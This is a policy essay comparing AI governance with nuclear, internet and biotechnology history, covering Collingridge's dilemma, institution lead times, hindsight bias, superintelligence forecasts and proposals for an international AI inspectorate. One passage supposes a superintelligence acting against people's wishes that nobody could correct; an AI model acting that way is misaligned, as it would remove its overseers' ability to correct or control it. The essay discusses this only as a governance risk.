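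He thinks money is the new element in AI's case. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, and he cites a colleague's remark that winding it down would not have caused a stock market crash. The companies developing AI depend on enormous investments and borrowing, so a government that stopped them might bring down the economy too.

Tooze is right about the way many politicians use the Manhattan Project, but his objection is weaker against people who use history as a warning. The Baruch Plan failed, and the norm against editing embryos did not stop He Jiankui, so neither story is very reassuring. Tooze also identified the role of money by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project and noticing how they differed.

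No precedent combines financial markets' dependence on the internet in 1999 with the threat nuclear weapons posed to the world in 1962. An analyst can study each feature in the year that shows it best and still not learn how they would interact. Investors might make a dangerous technology safer because they have so much to lose, or they might lobby against every limit. Both have happened in milder cases, but the analyst can't tell from those cases which to expect.

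### Collingridge's dilemma

The dilemma that Vermeer applies to the internet comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. People seldom know a technology's harms while it is still easy to change. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge puts it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

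People who match AI's present maturity rely on the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and people who match its endpoint rely on the second. Neither half settles the question. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. He wanted decisions that people could correct. Genus and Stirling list some of his methods, such as keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on just one, and choosing designs that still work tolerably when someone makes a mistake. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure.

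His clearest example of an uncontrollable technology was civilian nuclear power, which turned out better than he feared. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the United States has had one large reactor accident, at Three Mile Island, with no expected deaths from radiation. Chernobyl is expected to cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer, but pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

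The article attributes nuclear power's good record to conditions that make it easier to control. There are few plants, competent organisations run them, everyone recognises the need for care, and engineers can add successive layers of protection. The hardest technologies to manage are those with diffuse, expansive and poorly defined capabilities, a description that fits AI in everyday use almost perfectly. Training frontier models is closer to nuclear power, because a handful of companies do it in large data centres. But reactor operators learned from years of running stable designs, while AI companies change their designs every few months.

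The dilemma may be milder at the frontier than in the rest of the industry. Existing AI products are hard to change because hundreds of millions of people already depend on them, but the next model may be easier to change because it has no users yet.

### Two ways to match an endpoint

People compare AI's endpoint with a precedent in two ways. Some compare AI's final state with the precedent's mature state, for example superintelligence with nuclear technology after 1970. This helps to work out what rules the world will eventually need, and it requires a forecast of what AI will become but not of when. OpenAI's proposal makes this kind of comparison. OpenAI wrote that the world would need such an agency "eventually", and suggested that companies first adopt parts of the system voluntarily and that individual countries then make it law.

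Others count backwards. They pick a turning point in each history, estimate how far AI is from its own, and go back the same distance in the precedent:

matching date = precedent's turning point − years until AI's turning point

This helps to decide what to do first. If superintelligence corresponds to the first atomic test in July 1945, the result depends heavily on the forecast:

| Superintelligence is | AI today matches | What people had then | What someone might do first |
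|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years off | mid-1943 | a secret crash programme and an unknown rival | protect secrets, find out what the rival is doing, work on safety |
| 10 years off | mid-1935 | Szilárd's idea of a chain reaction, and no element to sustain one | agree among researchers on what to publish |
| 30 years off | mid-1915 | four years' knowledge of the atomic nucleus | pay for basic research and wait |

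Many of the researchers Hatz surveyed implicitly count back from an expected turning point when they compare AI with the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb. This method is useful for questions about preparation, but it matches the two technologies only by their distance from the turning point. In 1943 nobody was buying nuclear products or suing over them, so the comparison does not help a legislator working on a liability bill.

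Confusing the two methods leads to bad advice. Even if the world will need an IAEA for AI once superintelligence exists, that doesn't mean governments should found one this year with the powers the IAEA had in 1997. And although today's AI resembles the early internet, people may still need to prepare for AI that doesn't. Using the expected endpoint to decide what to do this year requires an estimate of how long the preparations will take.

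### How long an institution takes to build

The calculation needs only an expected arrival date and a delay:

latest start = expected arrival − time needed to build the institution

Nuclear history gives several possible delays, which differ mainly in the event they are counted from. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima but about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. The table gives the latest start date if superintelligence arrives 2, 10 or 30 years after December 2026.

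| Delay in nuclear history | Length | 2 years off | 10 years off | 30 years off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, from the Cuban Missile Crisis | 8 months | 2028 | 2036 | 2056 |
| IAEA, from Eisenhower's speech to opening | 3½ years | 2025, too late | 2033 | 2053 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from serious talks to entry into force | 5 years | 2023, too late | 2031 | 2051 |
| Additional Protocol, from the discovery in Iraq | 6 years | 2022, too late | 2030 | 2050 |
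| IAEA, from Hiroshima | 12 years | 2016, too late | 2024, too late | 2044 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, from Hiroshima | almost 25 years | 2004, too late | 2012, too late | 2032 |
| Additional Protocol, from Hiroshima | almost 52 years | 1977, too late | 1985, too late | 2005, too late |

If superintelligence is two years away, only the hotline would be ready in time. If it is ten years away, governments could build any of these institutions, provided they decided to act by about 2030 and then moved as fast as they did in the past once they had decided. If they instead took as long as they did after Hiroshima, even 30 years would not be enough to set up inspections with the right to search for undeclared sites.

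The shorter delays are optimistic for AI because they are counted from when a president had already made a proposal or the superpowers had already found a common interest. The major powers have done nothing comparable about superintelligence. An institution can also open long before it is effective. The IAEA would count as ready "in time" when it opened in 1957, although it had almost no power over the weapons that worried people.

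The longer delays start from an event that showed everyone the danger, and for AI the equivalent event might be the arrival of superintelligence itself. No nuclear institution was ready before the first bomb. People who base the comparison on AI's expected endpoint are asking governments to have institutions ready before superintelligence arrives, which may be wise but has little support from the nuclear precedent.

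Governments could also delay superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. That order makes sense on their forecast, because a treaty negotiated at anything like the speed of the 1960s could not be ready by 2027. If a pause moved superintelligence from 2028 to 2031, an agency begun today on Eisenhower's schedule could open in 2030.

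An official who doesn't know which forecast to believe can still estimate the effect of waiting. Suppose she thinks forecasts of 2, 10 and 30 years are equally likely to be right (these odds are invented), and that an agency takes five years to build. It will be ready in time in two of the three cases if she starts now, but in only one if she starts in 2032. Real odds would be spread over many more years, so each year of waiting would slightly lower her chance of being ready in time.

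The same reasoning applies to people who reject non-proliferation for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that controls can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, so governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include better screening of DNA orders and security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They admit that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government has done little of it so far. Hospitals can't rebuild their computer systems in a few months, so work on resilience has to start before the dangerous capability exists. That means it too depends on some view of where AI is going.

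### How fast AI moves between stages

Much of the dispute about speed comes from measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly mean how fast organisations change, while the AI Futures Project means how fast AI capabilities improve. A company could have an AI that outperforms every human researcher while most offices still use AI to draft emails.

Slow adoption protects people from sudden unemployment but does little against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. It also wouldn't slow a company that used AI to build better AI, since the company would be using its own product. This possibility, recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to think AI might pass through several stages in a year.

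The newest evidence is a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, even with the settings of the most bullish of them.

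METR would not have been surprised, though, by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The forecast for 2027 would then lose much of its support, since the group says METR's report was the biggest single reason it changed its mind.

Narayanan replied in a 2026 note on a chart of how much of its research work Anthropic has automated. He lists several steps between delegating a task to AI and an intelligence explosion, and says people keep treating one step as proof of the next. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in AI research, where people will still do the work that nobody can specify as a task. Naam (2026) is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence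 explosion"?*.

The comparison with software is reasonable, but METR's estimate concerns the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, which is closer to what matters than lines of code. Narayanan has also qualified his position somewhat. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. The two sides now agree fairly well on what evidence would show which is right.

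### What people can undo

Late control of a technology can work well, as it did with cars. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards. Regulators could act late because the air recovered, but late control fails when the damage is sudden or permanent.

Developers can correct some AI problems after they appear, but not all of them. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the company can fix the chatbot, though too late for some patients. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back. A superintelligence that acted against people's wishes might leave nobody able to correct it. It would be reasonable to judge the chatbot by its record so far, and the release of a very capable open model by what people might do with it in two years.

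Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance powers. They worry that emergency controls on AI would become a permanent power over what people may build and publish. Other restrictions were temporary or shrank before they became law. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Courts and presidents eventually undid most controls on encryption.

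Tooze argues that every large investment in data centres makes it more expensive to slow down, and that the cost is already close to unbearable. If he is right, the United States has reached the second half of Collingridge's dilemma at the frontier as well, years before anyone has seen what superintelligence would do. That is a reason to prefer setting small limits early over waiting to impose large ones.

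### How good the forecasts are

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. By the end of that decade six countries had tested a bomb and Israel almost certainly had some, so he overestimated the spread by a factor of at least two. But he was arguing for a test ban, and within seven years governments had adopted both a test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A warning that persuades people to prevent something will later look like a bad forecast. The forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 could fail in the same way, since they assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

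Other forecasts underestimated how quickly nuclear technology would develop. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Szilárd thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards. General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need about 20 years to build a bomb. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Groves and the CIA were wrong despite having access to more secrets than almost anyone. Bush and Conant, who had said in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, came much closer.

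Forecasts about AI have a similar record. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought that an "ultraintelligent" machine would probably exist before 2000. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the present day.

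The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions within a year. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. The forecasters considered that the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident", but three months later they brought their dates sharply forward.

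They deserve credit for publishing their mistakes, which few forecasters do. Still, a policy that depended on one of their dates would have needed rewriting several times this year. The lead-time table is less sensitive to changes in the forecast. In November, their various methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, all too soon for a new international agency to be ready. An official needs to know only whether superintelligence is likely to come before the institution could be ready, and can often answer that without knowing the year.

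### Preparing now and acting at a threshold

Since nobody can settle the date, several people on both sides suggest preparing now and acting when AI reaches a stated threshold. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that an international authority inspect only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and that projects below it be exempt from licences and audits. Narayanan and Kapoor planned in 2025 to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system that shows when agents cross such thresholds. Stating a threshold also answers their question about where the restrictions would stop.

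A regulatory threshold based on computing power is easy to measure, but it goes out of date when someone finds a way to train models with less computing power. A threshold of "superintelligence" would be hard to apply because people might argue for years about whether it had arrived. Narayanan suggests regulating fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people in the process. An inspector could ask who approved each step, which is a much more factual question than whether an AI is superintelligent. But a company could have someone approve everything without reading it, so the rule would also have to say what that person must check.

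The Clinton administration's promise to reconsider internet privacy shows how a threshold can fail. It led to no general law because it depended on Congress to act. A restriction on AI should therefore take effect automatically when its threshold is met. It should also lapse after a year or two unless legislators vote to renew it, which should ease the worry about permanent powers.

Iraq hid its enrichment programme from inspectors who checked only what it had declared. AI companies could likewise cross a threshold inside their own laboratories months before they released anything. METR saw the evidence for its estimate only because Anthropic gave it access, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic removed the most useful part from the published report, supposedly because it might help competitors. A regulator would need the right to see that evidence.

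The threshold must also come early enough to leave time for a response. If AI could go from noticeably speeding up research to replacing researchers in about a year, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, the whole response has to take less than a year. Of the nuclear delays in the table, only the hotline's was that short, and a hotline needs no inspectors. Governments would have to pass the law, hire the inspectors and test the methods beforehand, so that only the decision to use them remained. This would take some money and political effort even if superintelligence never came, but much less than restricting the whole industry now.

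The compromise won't satisfy everyone. Lifland and colleagues believe AI companies should already be pausing or slowing down, so for them the threshold has passed. Kapoor and Narayanan would still object to licences for new models. But an official who expects superintelligence in 2028 and one who expects it in 2056 could vote for the same bill, since they disagree only about how soon it would take effect.

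## Testing whether the conclusion survives a change of date

An official who has based her advice on 1946 can check it by asking what she would have advised if she had picked 1939 or 1956. If the advice stays the same, a colleague's preference for another year hardly matters. If it changes, she has learned which fact it depends on. The check works only if she describes each year correctly, and analysts commonly make four errors in these descriptions.

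### Knowing how it ended

Knowing that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 makes it hard to take the negotiations of 1946 seriously. Fischhoff, a psychologist, measured this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. His paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003) describes how he gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage, about the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, mentioned that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, that the mountains suited their tactics, and that British officers learned caution only after several defeats.

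One group read the passage alone. Each of four other groups read it with a final sentence giving a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. False endings had the same effect. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

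The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory rated the importance of the officers' new caution at 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

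Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists three in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect, but the other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed. The bias is probably real, though perhaps less dependable than its fame suggests.

An analyst is relying on hindsight if one of her reasons uses a fact from after the date she chose. One example is "The Baruch Plan was doomed because the Soviet bomb was three years away", since nobody knew in 1946 how far away the bomb was. Henry Wallace's objection that the plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its bargaining cards first is a sound reason, because he made it at the time.

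A researcher can also imagine the opposite outcome and consider which facts would then seem important. If the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy had succeeded, historians would cite the UN commission's vote of ten to none. They would also cite the report that autumn by the commission's scientists, including the Soviet ones, who saw no technical reason why control couldn't work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances could have produced a deal. They may be right, but they reached that conclusion knowing that the talks had failed.

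Later knowledge is still good evidence of whether a rule worked. The 1991 discovery in Iraq shows a weakness in the 1970 inspections, but not that negotiators at the time should have foreseen it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on Fischhoff's experiment, warns that people who see no surprises in the past may often be surprised in the future.

### Features that never existed together

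"After Hiroshima the world saw the danger and sent in inspectors" is a mixed-date comparison. The way to catch one is to date each feature and look for a year in which all of them were true:

| Feature | When it existed |
|---|---|
| Sense of crisis that gave radical plans a hearing | 1944 to 1951 |
| International agency with inspectors | from 1957 |
| Treaty requiring inspection of all declared peaceful material in member states without the bomb | from 1970 |
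| Inspectors who can look for undeclared sites, where governments consent | from 1997 |

The sense of crisis passed six years before the agency opened and 46 years before its inspectors got the power to look for hidden sites. Röhrlich's warning against "ahistorical juxtapositions" applies here.

Even these dates can make a rule look more effective than it was, because inspectors may have a power they don't use. Under its older agreements, the agency could already ask for a special inspection. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, reports that the agency did so over suspected undeclared activity only once, in North Korea in 1993. The year before, the agency's board had discussed keeping such inspections for "rare occasions". According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, reworking the system after the discovery in Iraq took five years. The IAEA reports that the stronger rules were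 in force in 141 states by March 2023, so "inspections like the IAEA's" refers to the result of more than 60 years' work.

A comparison without dates can hide the same mistake. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). For nuclear energy, whether that is true depends on the year. In 1957 Congress capped what the American industry would have to pay for an accident, and operators began inspecting one another's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

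### Only the technologies that mattered

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting that the research institute RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants, including two former members of Congress, imagined a world in 2045 in which AI had made people flourish. They worked out how the world might have got there, listened to three case studies from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and then revised their scenarios. Afterwards the discussion moved from finding flaws in the scenarios to broader questions about institutions.

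One case study was about whether AI would transform the economy or have more limited effects. Its examples couldn't help answer that, because they were technologies, such as electricity, that did transform the economy. This choice did no harm to the study's aim, which was to help people imagine a wider range of possibilities, but it would be a serious flaw in a forecast.

Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how governments had handled them. That is a sensible way to test popular ideas, but it leaves out technologies that failed, because nobody wants to copy the rules for those. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

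Readers should therefore be suspicious of a list of precedents that includes no disappointments. One disappointment from nuclear history is the plan by American engineers in the 1960s to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Diplomats took the idea seriously enough to give it its own article in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises countries without the bomb the benefits of peaceful explosions. The United States dropped its programme in the 1970s, and the article has had no practical effect since. Negotiators who write an AI treaty around the capabilities people expect in 2026 could make the same mistake, so they should make the treaty's list of dangerous capabilities easy to amend.

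### An old description of AI

Comparisons also go wrong when AI changes and the author doesn't update them. Three works in Hatz's review, from 2021 and 2024, object to an IAEA for AI partly because people didn't agree on AI's risks as they had agreed on the bomb's after 1945. People still disagree, but the sides have changed. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. An objection based on scepticism in 2021 needs checking against these newer positions.

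The telltale sign is that an author gives a date for the precedent but not for AI. An author who answers Alexander's question in advance, by naming the event that would end the match, has a reason to re-examine the comparison.

### Should states create an AI inspectorate within a year?

Two appeals in November 2026 raise the question of whether states should try to create, within a year, an international body that can inspect frontier AI developers.

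Guterres made the later and broader appeal at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own report, he asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI's risks. He wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do this alone. He urged governments to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will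 have to pursue the framework.

The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is more cautious. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to following safety standards under national authorities, and to warning one another of serious incidents. Developers promise to include ways to shut down their models, even during training. They also promise to support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse.

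The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signers of the Paris Call, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 leaders from AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day after the launch that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

Neither appeal asks for inspectors who can enter a developer's building. "Independent oversight" could mean such inspectors, or a committee that reads the companies' reports. The stronger version is worth testing because Guterres himself has explained why the weaker one may fail. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

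This comparison matches stages by similarity of situation, since in each year in the table people were deciding who, if anyone, should check a new technology. "Absent" means that AI and the precedent differ in that respect.

| | AI, December 2026 | Nuclear, 1946 | Nuclear, 1970 | Internet, 1995 | Biotechnology, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | a few companies, mostly in two countries | partial: only one state had the bomb | close: five states had tested one | absent: countless firms could build on it | partial: few laboratories, but many could soon join |
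| Private or state control | private | absent: the state owned everything | partial: states held the bombs, companies ran power plants | close: companies had just taken over | absent: mostly public institutes |
| Agreement on the harm | developers themselves disagree | absent: everyone had seen Hiroshima | absent: most governments feared further spread | partial: people disagreed, but about smaller harms | partial: experts agreed on caution without knowing the danger |
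| What can be inspected | data centres and chips; models only with the developer's help | partial: mines and huge plants, but no software | partial: material that inspectors could weigh | absent: no short list of sites to visit | partial: laboratories, but small ones that are easy to hide |
| Existing institutions | UN panel and dialogue, national testing institutes, no inspectors | close: a UN commission that could only talk | absent: an agency with 13 years' experience | close: standards groups without inspectors | absent: a funder that could enforce its rules |
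| Advice on an inspectorate | | only if the leading powers open up at the same time | inspect the countries that are behind, and expect the leaders to exempt themselves | none; agree on technical standards | none; set levels of precaution and enforce them at home |

The marks are the author's illustration, not findings from a study, and other analysts could reasonably change several. For example, they might mark the number of actors in 1970 as only a partial likeness, because AI has no threshold as clear as a bomb test. Adding up the marks would be a mistake because some rows matter more than others for a given decision. For a decision about inspection, the row on what inspectors could examine matters more than the row on private or state control.

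The advice from 1970 is less encouraging than it sounds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the nuclear powers from inspection. They later opened only civilian sites of their own choosing. Today's frontier developers are mainly in the United States and China, which correspond to the nuclear powers. Inspections on the 1970 terms would therefore cover developers in other countries but exempt the companies that people worry about most.

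### Moving each date

| Date used | Five to ten years earlier | Five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1946 | 1939: almost nothing to inspect, so scientists hold back dangerous results. *Changes* | 1956: found a modest agency that inspects what governments submit. *Changes* |
| Nuclear, 1970 | 1963: ban only what each side can detect from outside, and send no inspectors. *Changes* | 1980: the same as in 1970. *Holds* |
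| Internet, 1995 | 1988: set up a centre for reporting incidents, without inspectors. *Holds on inspectors* | 2005: hold an international forum, without inspectors. *Holds on inspectors* |
| Biotechnology, 1975 | 1967: nobody can join DNA yet, so wait. *Holds on inspectors* | 1985: rely on national agencies. *Holds on inspectors* |

The advice drawn from nuclear history changes most with the date chosen. In October 1956, ten years after the Baruch Plan stalled, governments approved the IAEA's founding statute with Soviet support. By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and the new agency would not threaten it. Members could also expect help with reactors.

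In negotiating the test ban of 1963, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The two sides gave up on inspections and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect by itself. Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, but they can't show what runs inside it. A ban modelled on the 1963 treaty could therefore limit the size of data centres but not the behaviour of AI models.

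An analyst who compares AI with the internet reaches the same conclusion whether they choose 1988 or 2005. After Morris's program spread in 1988, the US government paid for a centre where operators could report attacks and get help. In 2005 a UN summit agreed on a forum to discuss the internet, with no decision-making power. Compulsory independent audits across many countries came only with the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022.

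### What the changes reveal

No leading power let an international body inspect its most advanced work at any of these 12 dates. The closest case was in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of missiles. Each country's inspectors then visited the other's bases and kept watch outside one of its missile factories. That was 17 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the inspectors came from the rival country rather than an international agency.

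Technical groundwork, by contrast, was possible at most dates once the technology existed. Scientists from both blocs worked together on the UN commission in 1946, the superpowers set up a hotline in 1963, biologists agreed on containment levels in 1975, and engineers began pooling attack reports in 1988. Guterres's starting point and most of the Paris Call are this kind of work. Existing UN bodies could do some of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)).

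These two conclusions deserve some confidence, but the 12 dates are not independent cases. The same few governments appear in most of them, and the Cold War shaped all the nuclear ones. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years can also reply that the old pace would be too slow. That is a fair reply, because the fact that nobody has built such an inspectorate in a year doesn't prove it can't be done.

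Whether to have inspectors at all depends on the date and precedent chosen, and two facts about AI explain most of the difference between the answers. The first is how much computing power a dangerous model will need over the next several years. If it needs a giant data centre, inspectors will have a short list of places to visit, as they did with uranium plants. If a few hundred chips are enough, the internet is the better precedent. The second fact, which Hatz reports from a study of controls on computing power by Girish Sastry and colleagues, is that once a developer releases a trained model, other people can run it without training anything. Inspecting the data centre after the release is too late to prevent this, and nuclear technology has no real equivalent.

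The other fact is whether governments treat frontier models as commercial products or military secrets. Governments have let inspectors into power stations far more readily than into bomb factories. As long as companies sell their best models to the public, an inspector learns less that a rival could use. If the best models move into secret state programmes, the objections of 1946 apply in full. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding that supports this, on American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For complex technologies, helping another country with safety required a great deal of trust, because it involved close technical work that could expose sensitive information.

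The official should therefore advise against promising a full inspectorate within a year. She should support spending the year on common tests, incident reports, and finding out how small a dangerous model can get. A small team that visits companies only by invitation would also be worth trying, because inspectors could practise before anyone depends on them.

Macron has suggested making the invitation harder to refuse by requiring acceptance of the Paris principles for access to markets. That would give governments some of the hold over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists through its grants, and it would not need American or Chinese consent. But it would do little about models that a company uses only internally, and it wouldn't bind a developer that can do without the customers. The United States might also retaliate.

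### What a published comparison should state

Readers can check a comparison for themselves if the author states four things. For the conclusion about leading powers, they would be:

1. The decision: whether states should try to create, within a year, an international body that can inspect frontier AI developers.
2. Both dates: AI in December 2026 and nuclear technology in 1970.
3. The matching rule: a similar situation, in which a handful of actors have a dangerous capability and governments are deciding who should check them.
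4. The nearest date at which the conclusion changes: 1987, when the superpowers first agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile bases.

The fourth item takes the most work and is the easiest to leave out. An author who cites 1946 to show that any international agency for AI is hopeless would have to write down 1956. A reader who thinks the leading powers in AI are already as evenly matched as the nuclear powers were in 1956 could then see where to disagree.
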